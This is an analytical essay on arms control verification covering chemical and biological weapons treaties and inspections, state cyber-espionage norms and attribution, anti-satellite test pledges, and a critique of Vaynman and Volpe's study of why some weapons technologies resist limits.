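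The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of both kinds of weapon in war, but not their possession. Many states joined on condition that they could reply in kind, so for them it was only a promise not to strike first. Italy broke it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq broke it in the 1980s. Two later treaties banned the weapons themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

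Integration cannot easily explain the difference, because it is similar for both kinds of weapon. Vaynman and Volpe point out that armies confine both to specialised units, and that the civilian chemical and biotechnology industries each reach into many parts of the economy.

Biological weapons are less legible than chemical weapons but got their treaty first, which complicates the comparison. Britain proposed dealing with them separately in 1968 because a chemical ban looked much harder to negotiate. Armies had fought with gas and kept large stocks of it, but few generals expected germs to be useful on a battlefield. President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries. A government that means to disarm anyway has less need to check on others, as with the Moscow Treaty of 2002. The Soviet Union was also still refusing foreign inspectors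 in 1972, but had accepted them by 1993. A fairer comparison is therefore between the chemical treaty and the inspection protocol for biological weapons that governments negotiated in the 1990s and abandoned in 2001.

### Tonnes and grams

The physical differences are large, though the entries below are only typical cases.

| Property | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters to an army | Usually many tonnes | Kilograms or less |
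| Starting material | Particular chemicals, some with few makers | A small living sample that multiplies |
| What a state has to keep | Filled munitions or bulk tanks | A seed culture in a freezer |
| Traces left behind | Breakdown products that can last for years | Often microbes that also occur in nature |
| Time to convert a civilian plant | Probably weeks or more | Possibly days |

Inspectors cannot account for biological agents the way they account for uranium, because the agents multiply. A culture that doubles thirty times grows about a billionfold, so a missing milligram could matter as much as a missing tonne. A state that can grow a biological weapon when it wants one also does not need to keep a large stock.

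Chemical weapons can leave residues that remain detectable for years, even if the attacker tries to conceal the attack. In 1992 investigators took soil from a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed four years earlier, and a British laboratory found traces of nerve agent in it. The weapons themselves can last even longer. Japan left chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War, and by January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

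Biological work leaves some traces too. UNSCOM disproved Iraq's account partly with import records, which showed that the country had bought tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing microbes, far more than its hospitals could use. But the inspectors had exceptional powers, and Iraq had bought from foreign firms that kept records. A smaller programme might have bought too little to stand out.

### How chemical inspections work

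The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless a state intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in amounts that fit that use. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the treaty also sorts some chemicals into three lists, called *schedules*, mainly by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful industry uses them.

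States first declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors check the declaration on site, seal or tag what they find, and watch it being destroyed. States also declare civilian plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold is higher for chemicals with more common peaceful uses. The last column below shows how the OPCW divided its 200 industry inspections in 2025, which covered 39 countries.

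| Category | Peaceful uses | When a state must declare a plant | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Few or none | At very small amounts; a state may hold 1 tonne in all | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Some | Above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale | Above 30 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Very wide | Generally above 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

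Almost two-thirds of the inspections were at plants that do not make listed chemicals in large quantities. These plants matter because some have flexible equipment that a state could use to make weapons.

Inspectors give most civilian plants two to five days' notice of a routine inspection. They compare the equipment and records with the plant's declaration, look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and may take samples. A plant that produces hundreds of tonnes of a chemical also generates invoices, deliveries and waste that should be consistent with one another.

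*Challenge inspections* are meant for sites a state has not declared. Any member can demand one anywhere on another's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and must then let it into the site within 108 hours, so the total delay can be five days. In that time, a government would struggle to empty a depot of several hundred tonnes of chemical weapons without satellites detecting it, but it could clear a freezer of biological samples in minutes. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing or prompt a retaliatory one at home.

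The negotiators used *managed access* to limit what inspections disclose. The inspected state can protect secrets as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, which keeps a company's recipe hidden. In a large complex, it may let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening them all. The OPCW also has rules on how its staff handle what they learn. In a speech reproduced as *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its deputy head called these rules essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

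The American chemical industry helped work out these rules and supported the treaty. But the Senate approved it in 1997 only on condition that no samples leave the United States for analysis, and Congress later allowed the president to refuse an inspection on security grounds. If other states copied these exceptions, the inspections would be much less useful.

### Large stocks and small remainders

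The treaty's main success was the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight states had declared stocks, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, an American rocket filled with nerve agent, on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304.34 tonnes. That is about 3,600 lorry loads at 20 tonnes each, and inspectors could watch it being destroyed.

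Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve-agent attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta. It declared 1,300 tons of chemicals at 26 locations, according to SOFX's *Syria Recovers Sarin Components and Undeclared Munitions From Three Assad Era Sites*. Other countries destroyed the chemicals Syria shipped out in 2014, and the OPCW has since confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. But Syria attacked Khan Shaykhun with nerve agent in 2017. Inspectors also found its forces responsible for attacks with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that is not on any of the convention's three lists.

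The OPCW had known for years that Syria's declaration was wrong. Its inspectors found 26 gaps and contradictions and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They also suspected that more than 100 other locations might have been involved in the programme. They could not find the weapons while Bashar al-Assad was in power. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and in May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets with the new government's help. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, a senior official told the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others should check the find.

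If three of 100 suspect sites held weapons, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have about an even chance of reaching at least one of the three. The team in Syria could do better than random selection because it had interviewed Assad's former weapons experts and the government had handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. Libya's case had been similar. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stockpile, and its new government revealed several hundred more munitions after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011.

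Even a cooperative government can lose track of small items. In August 2025, the experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said a local scrapyard had destroyed them a month earlier. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW does not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israel bombed some of the sites after Assad's fall.

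OPCW members have judged Syria by its conduct as well as its declaration. Inspectors still could not confirm the declaration in May 2026, but members restored Syria's voting rights in July, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported. The following month, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the hidden bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

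The Novichok poisonings involved far smaller quantities, which an accounting system built for tonnes can easily miss. Novichok is a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of nearly 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

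Two Russian chemists publicly described the secret Novichok programme in 1992, but the treaty's lists included no Novichok agents until members added some in 2019. Because the treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose, using these agents as weapons was already illegal, and members already had to declare any they held as weapons. Listing made the added agents subject to routine declarations and inspections as well.

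Chemical analysis did help identify the agent after the attack. OPCW laboratories tested blood and environmental samples and confirmed Britain's identification, but they did not establish who had used the agent. In February 2026 five European governments said that samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, contained a toxin first found in a frog. The OPCW's head replied that killing with any toxic chemical breaks the chemical treaty, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory, and that the biological treaty may also apply.

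The OPCW has confirmed a riot-control agent in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. Police may use this agent, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare, so proving a violation requires evidence of who used it and why, as well as laboratory identification.

### The Soviet programme under the biological treaty

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it signed, it began to expand its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, which makes it the largest known violation of the treaty. South Africa, also a party to the treaty, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

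The first strong outside evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had no right to inspect, so they could not settle the question, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on a single day.

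People provided information about the programme that satellites could not. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, described it after defecting to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work. Their hosts restricted what they could examine and denied that the programme existed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits that year. Those visits ended within a few years amid disputes over access, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories.

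Biopreparat was hard to identify as a weapons programme even though it was large. Satellites could photograph its buildings, and American analysts suspected several of them, but the analysts could not tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant. A few hidden laboratories would have given them even less evidence. Inspectors with a legal right to return might well have exposed so large a programme sooner.

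### Why the inspection protocol failed in 2001

The treaty's members agreed in 1994 to negotiate a protocol that might provide such a right. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation anywhere. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no redrafting would make it acceptable.

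Mahley's main technical objection was that the protocol would not detect violations. Chemical inspectors can compare a declared tonnage with a measured one, but visitors to a biological site would mostly have had to judge whether its staff, equipment and records fitted its stated purpose. A state could also have kept its weapons work at undeclared sites, and a visit that found nothing wrong might have given false confidence.

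In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, using harmless microbes, to learn whether such a plant would be detected. The equipment purchases reportedly drew no attention.

The same newspaper report showed what Washington had to hide. The plant was one of several secret biodefence projects, and in another the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials considered this work defensive and therefore legal. An inspector could not have confirmed the work's purpose from the objects alone, because the treaty permits work for protective purposes and a defensive test can look like weapons development.

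American drug companies objected for commercial reasons. A chemical maker can prove that it makes no nerve agent without revealing its recipes. In biotechnology, the microbe and the way a company grows it may be the trade secret, and an inspector might need to examine both. Because civilian and weapons work are harder to tell apart in biology, inspections risked exposing more trade secrets. The chemical industry had also helped design the inspections for the chemical weapons treaty, while the drug makers' association fought to narrow the visits in the biological weapons protocol.

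Neither objection explains why other rich countries reached the opposite conclusion. European governments supported the protocol even though they had large drug industries and the same microbes. The United States had more secret biodefence work to protect, and the new Bush administration was sceptical of several arms control treaties. But American negotiators had already pushed for weaker visits under Bill Clinton, so the change of president is not the whole explanation.

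Export controls were a separate obstacle to the protocol. The United States and its allies restrict sales of equipment and microbes that could help a weapons programme. Iran, Pakistan and several other states argued that members in good standing should face no such restrictions, because the treaty commits members to cooperate in peaceful biology. Western governments refused to give up the controls. Some of the objecting states might therefore have blocked the protocol even if Washington had accepted it.

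Legibility probably explains why the biological protocol promised so little assurance for the access it required, which made it easy to reject, but it does not explain who rejected it. The chemical treaty also misses small quantities, but its inspectors could start with 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Biological inspectors would have had to start by looking for small quantities, a problem the chemical inspectors still cannot solve.

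### Talks since 2001

For two decades after the American rejection, members mostly exchanged information and discussed how to carry out the treaty at home. They also submit yearly declarations about their laboratories, but nobody checks these declarations. In 2022 Russia used the treaty's complaint procedure to accuse the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia in the Security Council, and no investigation followed.

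Later that year members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including its compliance and verification. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. Software might pick out suspicious purchases or research, as UNSCOM's analysts did by hand, but someone would still have to visit a laboratory to learn what it was doing.

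The group made measurable progress in August 2026 on a body to review scientific developments, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates still disagreed sharply over controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment, the dispute that had divided them in 2001. They had five negotiating days left to finish their report for a review conference in 2027. When the group met again in Geneva on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

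## Rules on conduct where possession cannot be seen

A *cyber weapon* is code that lets its user break into other people's computers to steal, alter or destroy what is on them. A state can write and store it on ordinary laptops, whereas even a secret biological weapons programme needs a laboratory and living samples. No treaty limits which cyber weapons a state may have. Vaynman and Volpe rate them as hard to distinguish from civilian technology and highly integrated, the combination they expect to defeat most attempts at arms control.

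### Why nobody counts cyber weapons

A treaty can cut a missile force from 1,000 to 500, but a limit of 500 copies of a program would be meaningless, because anyone with one copy can make more in seconds at no cost. Inspectors also could not confirm that a state had destroyed its cyber weapons, because even if they watched officials wipe every computer in a building, another copy could be on a memory stick somewhere else.

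Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points, and testers use many of the same programs as attackers. Criminals and state hackers have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool, for years. A test is lawful if the network's owner has given permission, but an inspector cannot tell from the code whether the owner has. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers objected that the rules could stop them from sharing details of newly found flaws across borders, and in 2017 the group exempted that work.

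Making cyber weapons takes computers and skilled people but no rare material. In 2013 investigators at the American security company Mandiant traced years of thefts from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. They linked the unit to a 12-storey building in Shanghai that would look like an office block in a satellite photograph.

Showing a cyber weapon to an inspector could also make it useless, whereas a nuclear warhead still works after an inspector has studied its design. Many of the best cyber weapons exploit a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Once the maker learns of the flaw and issues a fix, the weapon stops working on every computer that installs the fix. Until then, the inspector's government could copy the weapon and use it. America's National Security Agency had a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a group calling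 itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial theft

A *limit on possession* restricts what a state may have, such as how many missiles, while a *limit on conduct* restricts what it may do, whatever it has. The Geneva Protocol's ban on using poison gas was a limit on conduct. Limits on conduct suit cyber weapons better than limits on possession because a state can hide a program but cannot always hide what it does to its victims.

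The United States and China tried a rule on conduct in September 2015. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage (Conventus Law, 2015). *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, reports that they also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious activity. The understanding was not a treaty and had no inspectors or stated penalty. But in the weeks before the summit, press leaks had suggested that Washington was considering sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets.

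The two presidents did not restrict ordinary spying. Hackers linked to China had recently taken the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office. Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* recounts that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, reacted with something close to professional admiration. American agencies also spied on foreign governments, and Washington did not want a rule against it.

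FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the best-known measurement of what happened next. FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant, studied 72 groups of hackers that it thought were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

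The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, so something else must have started it. The event that best fits the timing came in May 2014, when the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial spying, the first time it had charged foreign officials with this crime. Xi was also bringing the army's hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for their own ends, but the main reorganisation came only on 31 December 2015. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought several pressures, including the threat of sanctions, had "all contributed".

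A critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* thought FireEye's sample was too small to show a trend. The company saw mainly what happened on its customers' networks. Hackers who had learned to hide better would also have lowered the figures, but this could explain the whole fall only if their chance of being caught had dropped to about a fourteenth of what it was. The decline was probably real, at least among the groups and victims FireEye could see.

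The rule depended on why the hackers took something, so even a perfect count of break-ins would not have settled whether China was complying. In the spring of 2016 three groups got into the networks of four firms that made computer chips or chemicals for chips, but FireEye did not see the groups take any data. Hackers also went after navigation technology and other things that could help either an army or a company. To tell which of the two a theft was meant to help, an investigator would have to know who eventually used the data. In June 2016 an American official said the government was not yet ready to declare that China was fully complying.

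The restraint did not last. In December 2018 the United States charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long campaign of theft from technology companies. American officials accused China of breaking its 2015 promise, and Britain accused it of breaking a similar promise to London. China denied the charges. By then China and the United States were in a trade war, and China may have thought it had less to lose.

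The understanding never covered some of the hacking that now worries American officials most. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a conflict. China denied this too. *Cyber and digital technologies*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes espionage campaigns in 2025 that may have had the same aim. Such hackers do not need to steal trade secrets, and they do no visible damage until someone orders an attack.

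### Tracing an attack to a state

*Attribution* means identifying who carried out an attack. FireEye says it never gets a "smoking gun" and instead combines many small clues. Investigators look at the attackers' tools, working hours, software language settings, servers and choice of victims.

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a break-in came from a particular group, then finds three clues, each four times as likely if that group did it. If the clues are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if a rival could have planted all three together, they may be worth little more than one, and the odds are closer to 4 to 1. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted false clues by imitating North Korean code, and the United States later charged Russian officers with the attack. FireEye thinks human error usually exposes such forgeries.

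Tracing a cyberattack to the right country may not show that its government was responsible. China's hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye often could not tell how much the government directed them. A government that knows more may hesitate to publish its evidence, because that could reveal how it watches the attackers.

Attribution can also be slow. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack only in October 2020, and Russia denied involvement.

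Five months before that attack, a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Russians, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. One was that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The norms did not create a body to investigate violations or decide who was responsible.

The UN's talks have since become permanent. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of expert groups since 2004, followed by two working groups. In July 2025 the second working group agreed to set up a standing forum, the Global Mechanism. It held its first substantive session in New York in July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled meetings of the Mechanism's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December.

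Members still disagree about what the forum should produce. Russia called for legally binding agreements at the July session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while Western governments mostly prefer to apply existing law and the voluntary norms. Only 37 states had published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). But governments have become more willing to accuse each other. SIPRI found that more of them began publicly naming alleged attackers in 2025.

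### Why debris gives a test away

Destroying a satellite is much harder to hide than stealing a file. A *direct-ascent* anti-satellite weapon is a missile that flies straight up to its target without entering orbit. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, so the collision shatters it, and many pieces stay in orbit.

Radars on the ground can track pieces of debris about ten centimetres across or larger. Each piece follows a predictable path, so analysts can calculate backwards to the moment when the pieces were all in one place. This gives the time and position of the collision, and a catalogue of satellites shows which one is missing. The United States publishes much of its tracking data, and private companies run their own radars, so even a country without spy satellites can check the findings. So far, each country has destroyed only its own satellites, which leaves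 little doubt about who was responsible.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Trackable pieces |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | More than 3,500 |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 175 |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,800 |

The altitude determines how long the danger lasts. At 250 kilometres the air slows most pieces enough that they fall within weeks or months, but at 865 kilometres there is very little air. According to the *Focus Issue* from Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, more than 2,500 pieces from the Chinese test were still in orbit 18 years later. In its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, the foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all such tests, of which 2,773 remain in orbit.

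On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) cites Russia's test of November 2021 and China's earlier test, but not America's own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Canada joined in May 2022, and by January 2025 another 36 countries had made the same pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to nine with nine abstentions, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites this way, only the United States has made the pledge.

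No state is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite since Russia's test, but this is weak evidence that the pledge works. The four tests in the table took place over about 15 years. At that rate, there would be roughly a 30 per cent chance of no tests between November 2021 and April 2026 even without the pledge.

The United States also gives up little by making the pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a state can learn most of what it needs from missile-defence tests, because a satellite is usually an easier target than a warhead. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can lift a missile-defence interceptor to an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. The United States destroyed its own satellite in 2008 with one such interceptor, the SM-3, which it still has.

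States that have made the pledge may still develop and deploy such missiles, and use them in a war. They may also test them against an empty point in space, as SpacePolicyOnline's *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* points out. The pledge does not cover lasers, cyber attacks, jamming or weapons that attack from orbit. In February 2026 the US Space Force was deploying three electronic satellite jammers, according to The Washington Times (2026). The pledge would also not cover the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the American missile-defence project. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) states that these would be the first weapons a state had openly deployed in orbit.

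### When a rule on conduct can work

The case for limiting conduct rests on three premises: others will see the effects of a violation, they can identify the state responsible, and they will respond firmly enough to deter it. As a rough model, breaking the rule does not pay if

*G* < *v* × *a* × *r* × *C*.

*G* is what the violator gains, and *C* is the penalty it suffers if others respond. *v* is the chance that others notice the violation, *a* is the chance that they can then attribute it, and *r* is the chance that they then respond. Suppose victims notice half of all commercial thefts, investigators can attribute half of those, and governments respond to a third of the attributed cases. The penalty would have to be 12 times the gain to deter theft. For a destructive satellite test, *v* and *a* are close to 1, so a penalty of about three times the gain would be enough if *r* is still one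 third.

The premise that effects are visible is strong for debris but much weaker for theft. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never know. The hackers who spent years inside American infrastructure took care to have no visible effect. Attribution is also difficult, as described above, and a state that wants to avoid blame can choose a weapon that is harder to trace. Militaries already have reasons to choose such weapons in space. The Secure World Foundation reports that the only anti-satellite weapons in use in current wars are non-destructive, such as jammers.

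The premise about responses may be the weakest. The threat of sanctions seems to have helped produce the 2015 understanding, but a government has to be willing to accept the economic and diplomatic damage of carrying out such a threat. Russia's 2021 test brought widespread condemnation but no comparable penalty. Accusers may also have done similar things. Soon after Washington began publicly confronting China over hacking in 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance gave Beijing an easy reply.

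The most serious objection to a rule on conduct is that detection comes after the damage. Unlike a limit on possession, the rule gives no early warning, because the forbidden act is itself the harm. It can deter or punish a violation, but it cannot stop one under way.

This matters less when each violation does limited harm and the violator has to keep repeating it. If investigators catch only one theft in five, a state that steals once a month still has a 93 per cent chance of being caught at least once within a year, assuming detections are independent. The victim can still retaliate, and both sides can return to the rule afterwards. Commercial theft and brief jamming fit this description. A single anti-satellite test does too, though its debris may endanger other spacecraft for decades.

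A rule on conduct gives much less protection against an attack that could succeed in one blow. A state that disables its rival's power grid and communications at the start of a war may not care that everyone knows who did it, and the victim may be less able to respond. The same is true of an attack on the satellites that warn of nuclear missiles. Most of these satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, beyond the reach of nearly all current interceptors, and their altitude probably protects them better than any pledge about testing.

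## How much of the record legibility explains

Warships, missiles and cyber weapons all seem to fit the idea that legibility shapes arms control, but examples can be picked to suit an argument. Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid this by covering every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They drew on existing lists of military technologies, the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, and histories of failed talks. They found 24 technologies and split five of them into two periods each because those five had changed so much, which makes 29 episodes.

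### Four groups of weapons

Vaynman and Volpe rated each episode high or low on distinctiveness (how easily observers can tell military uses from civilian ones) and on integration (how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology). A treaty needs more checking when distinctiveness is low, and each check reveals more when integration is high. The two ratings sort the episodes into four groups, each with its own prediction.

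| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinctiveness** | **Permissive zone.** Few obstacles to agreement. Examples: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | **Disclosure constraint.** Agreements that rely on outside observation or restricted inspections. Examples: warships, tanks, aircraft |
| **Low distinctiveness** | **Detection constraint.** Agreements that are narrow or have intrusive inspections. Examples: nuclear and chemical technology | **Dead zone.** Almost no agreements. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, spacecraft since 1970 |

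In the dead zone, a treaty would need close inspections, but these would reveal more than either side could safely allow.

They used archives and treaty texts to judge how well each episode fitted the theory. By their own rating, 23 episodes strongly support it, one moderately supports it, five are neutral and none counts against it. Their results also show how often states reached any agreement.

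| Group | Episodes | With some agreement | Authors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | 2 | 2 | 2 strong |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 3 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Dead zone | 5 | 1 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

These counts support distinctiveness as an explanation much better than integration. All 18 episodes with distinctive weapons produced an agreement, though in three of them victors imposed it on a defeated country. Only four of the other 11 episodes produced one. Agreements were more common for widely used technologies (17 of 21 episodes) than for niche ones (five of eight), because most of the widely used weapons are also easy to recognise.

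Integration should matter most where weapons are hard to recognise, but there are only 11 such episodes. Three of the six with low integration produced an agreement, compared with one of the five with high integration. If the four agreements had been distributed among the 11 episodes by chance, the high-integration group would have had one or none about 35 per cent of the time.

Counting agreements is a crude test, because the theory also covers the form they take and why talks fail. The case for integration rests mainly on documents in which officials worry about what inspectors would see. The episodes also overlap. For example, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited both aircraft and armoured vehicles, so it supports the theory in both cases.

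Technologies that moved from one group to another, such as rockets and spacecraft, are better evidence. Drones are a weaker case. In 1987 several governments agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Civilian drones spread after 2006, when the United States issued its first commercial licence, and governments agreed no new limits. By 2012 the export rules covered only 7 per cent of drone systems, according to the online appendix to Vaynman and Volpe's study. But the appendix also records that the United States was trying to loosen the rules, and that in 2020 it relaxed them for some of its own advanced drones. American interest in selling drones may therefore explain the lack of new limits as much as the difficulty of telling military drones from civilian ones does.

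### Doubtful ratings

The authors rated the technologies themselves, and some of their decisions affect the result. They rated chemical weapons, airships, and biological weapons since 1953 as having low military integration but high civilian integration. They then classified chemical weapons as low integration overall and the other two as high. If they had classified chemical weapons the same way as biological ones, the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its intrusive inspections, would count as a success in the dead zone.

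Vaynman and Volpe reply that the outcome in a mixed case depends on whether military or commercial secrets weighed more in the negotiations. Chemical companies were used to regulation and had relatively few secrets left to lose, while biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries. The distinction is sensible, but Vaynman and Volpe drew it partly from the negotiations whose outcome they wanted to explain.

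Their reading of the Biological Weapons Convention, their one moderate case, depends on when the period of high integration began. They date it from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but the appendix says that the uses of biotechnology "exploded" only in 1973, once scientists could modify living organisms. States had signed the convention in 1972. If the period began in 1973, the convention would fall under the detection constraint, where they expect a narrow agreement or intrusive inspections, but it is a broad ban with no inspectors.

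They explain the convention partly by Washington's belief that Moscow had little reason to cheat, and suggest that the United States might have refused to sign if it had understood Soviet intentions better. This explanation is plausible, but it is political rather than technological.

The prediction for the detection constraint is also hard to disprove. Nuclear technology counts as strong support because states accepted inspectors. The Geneva Protocol counts because states banned only the use of the weapons, which others could observe without inspectors. The missile freeze of 1964 counts because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Negotiators' statements about detection can support all three ratings, but the outcomes could hardly have contradicted the theory.

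In other cases there was little demand for a limit. Motor vehicles, which fall in the dead zone, are on the list because armies have often mounted guns on civilian pickup trucks. The appendix records no attempt to limit them, yet counts the lack of a treaty as strong support. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles were rated neutral because states had other reasons not to want limits. By that standard motor vehicles should be neutral too, which would leave 22 strong cases.

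The study also rates distinctiveness only as high or low, which hides large differences. A uranium plant and a fermenter both score low, though inspectors can keep accounts only of the uranium. The study does not measure physical footprint separately, so it cannot show how much the scarcity of bomb material helped nuclear inspections.

This makes the total of 23 strong cases weaker evidence than it appears, but it does not overturn the finding that states rarely limit weapons they cannot tell from civilian technology.

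### What the study leaves out

Vaynman and Volpe cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They exclude components such as computer chips, technologies such as electricity that improve weapons, support functions such as communications, and means of production such as factory machinery.

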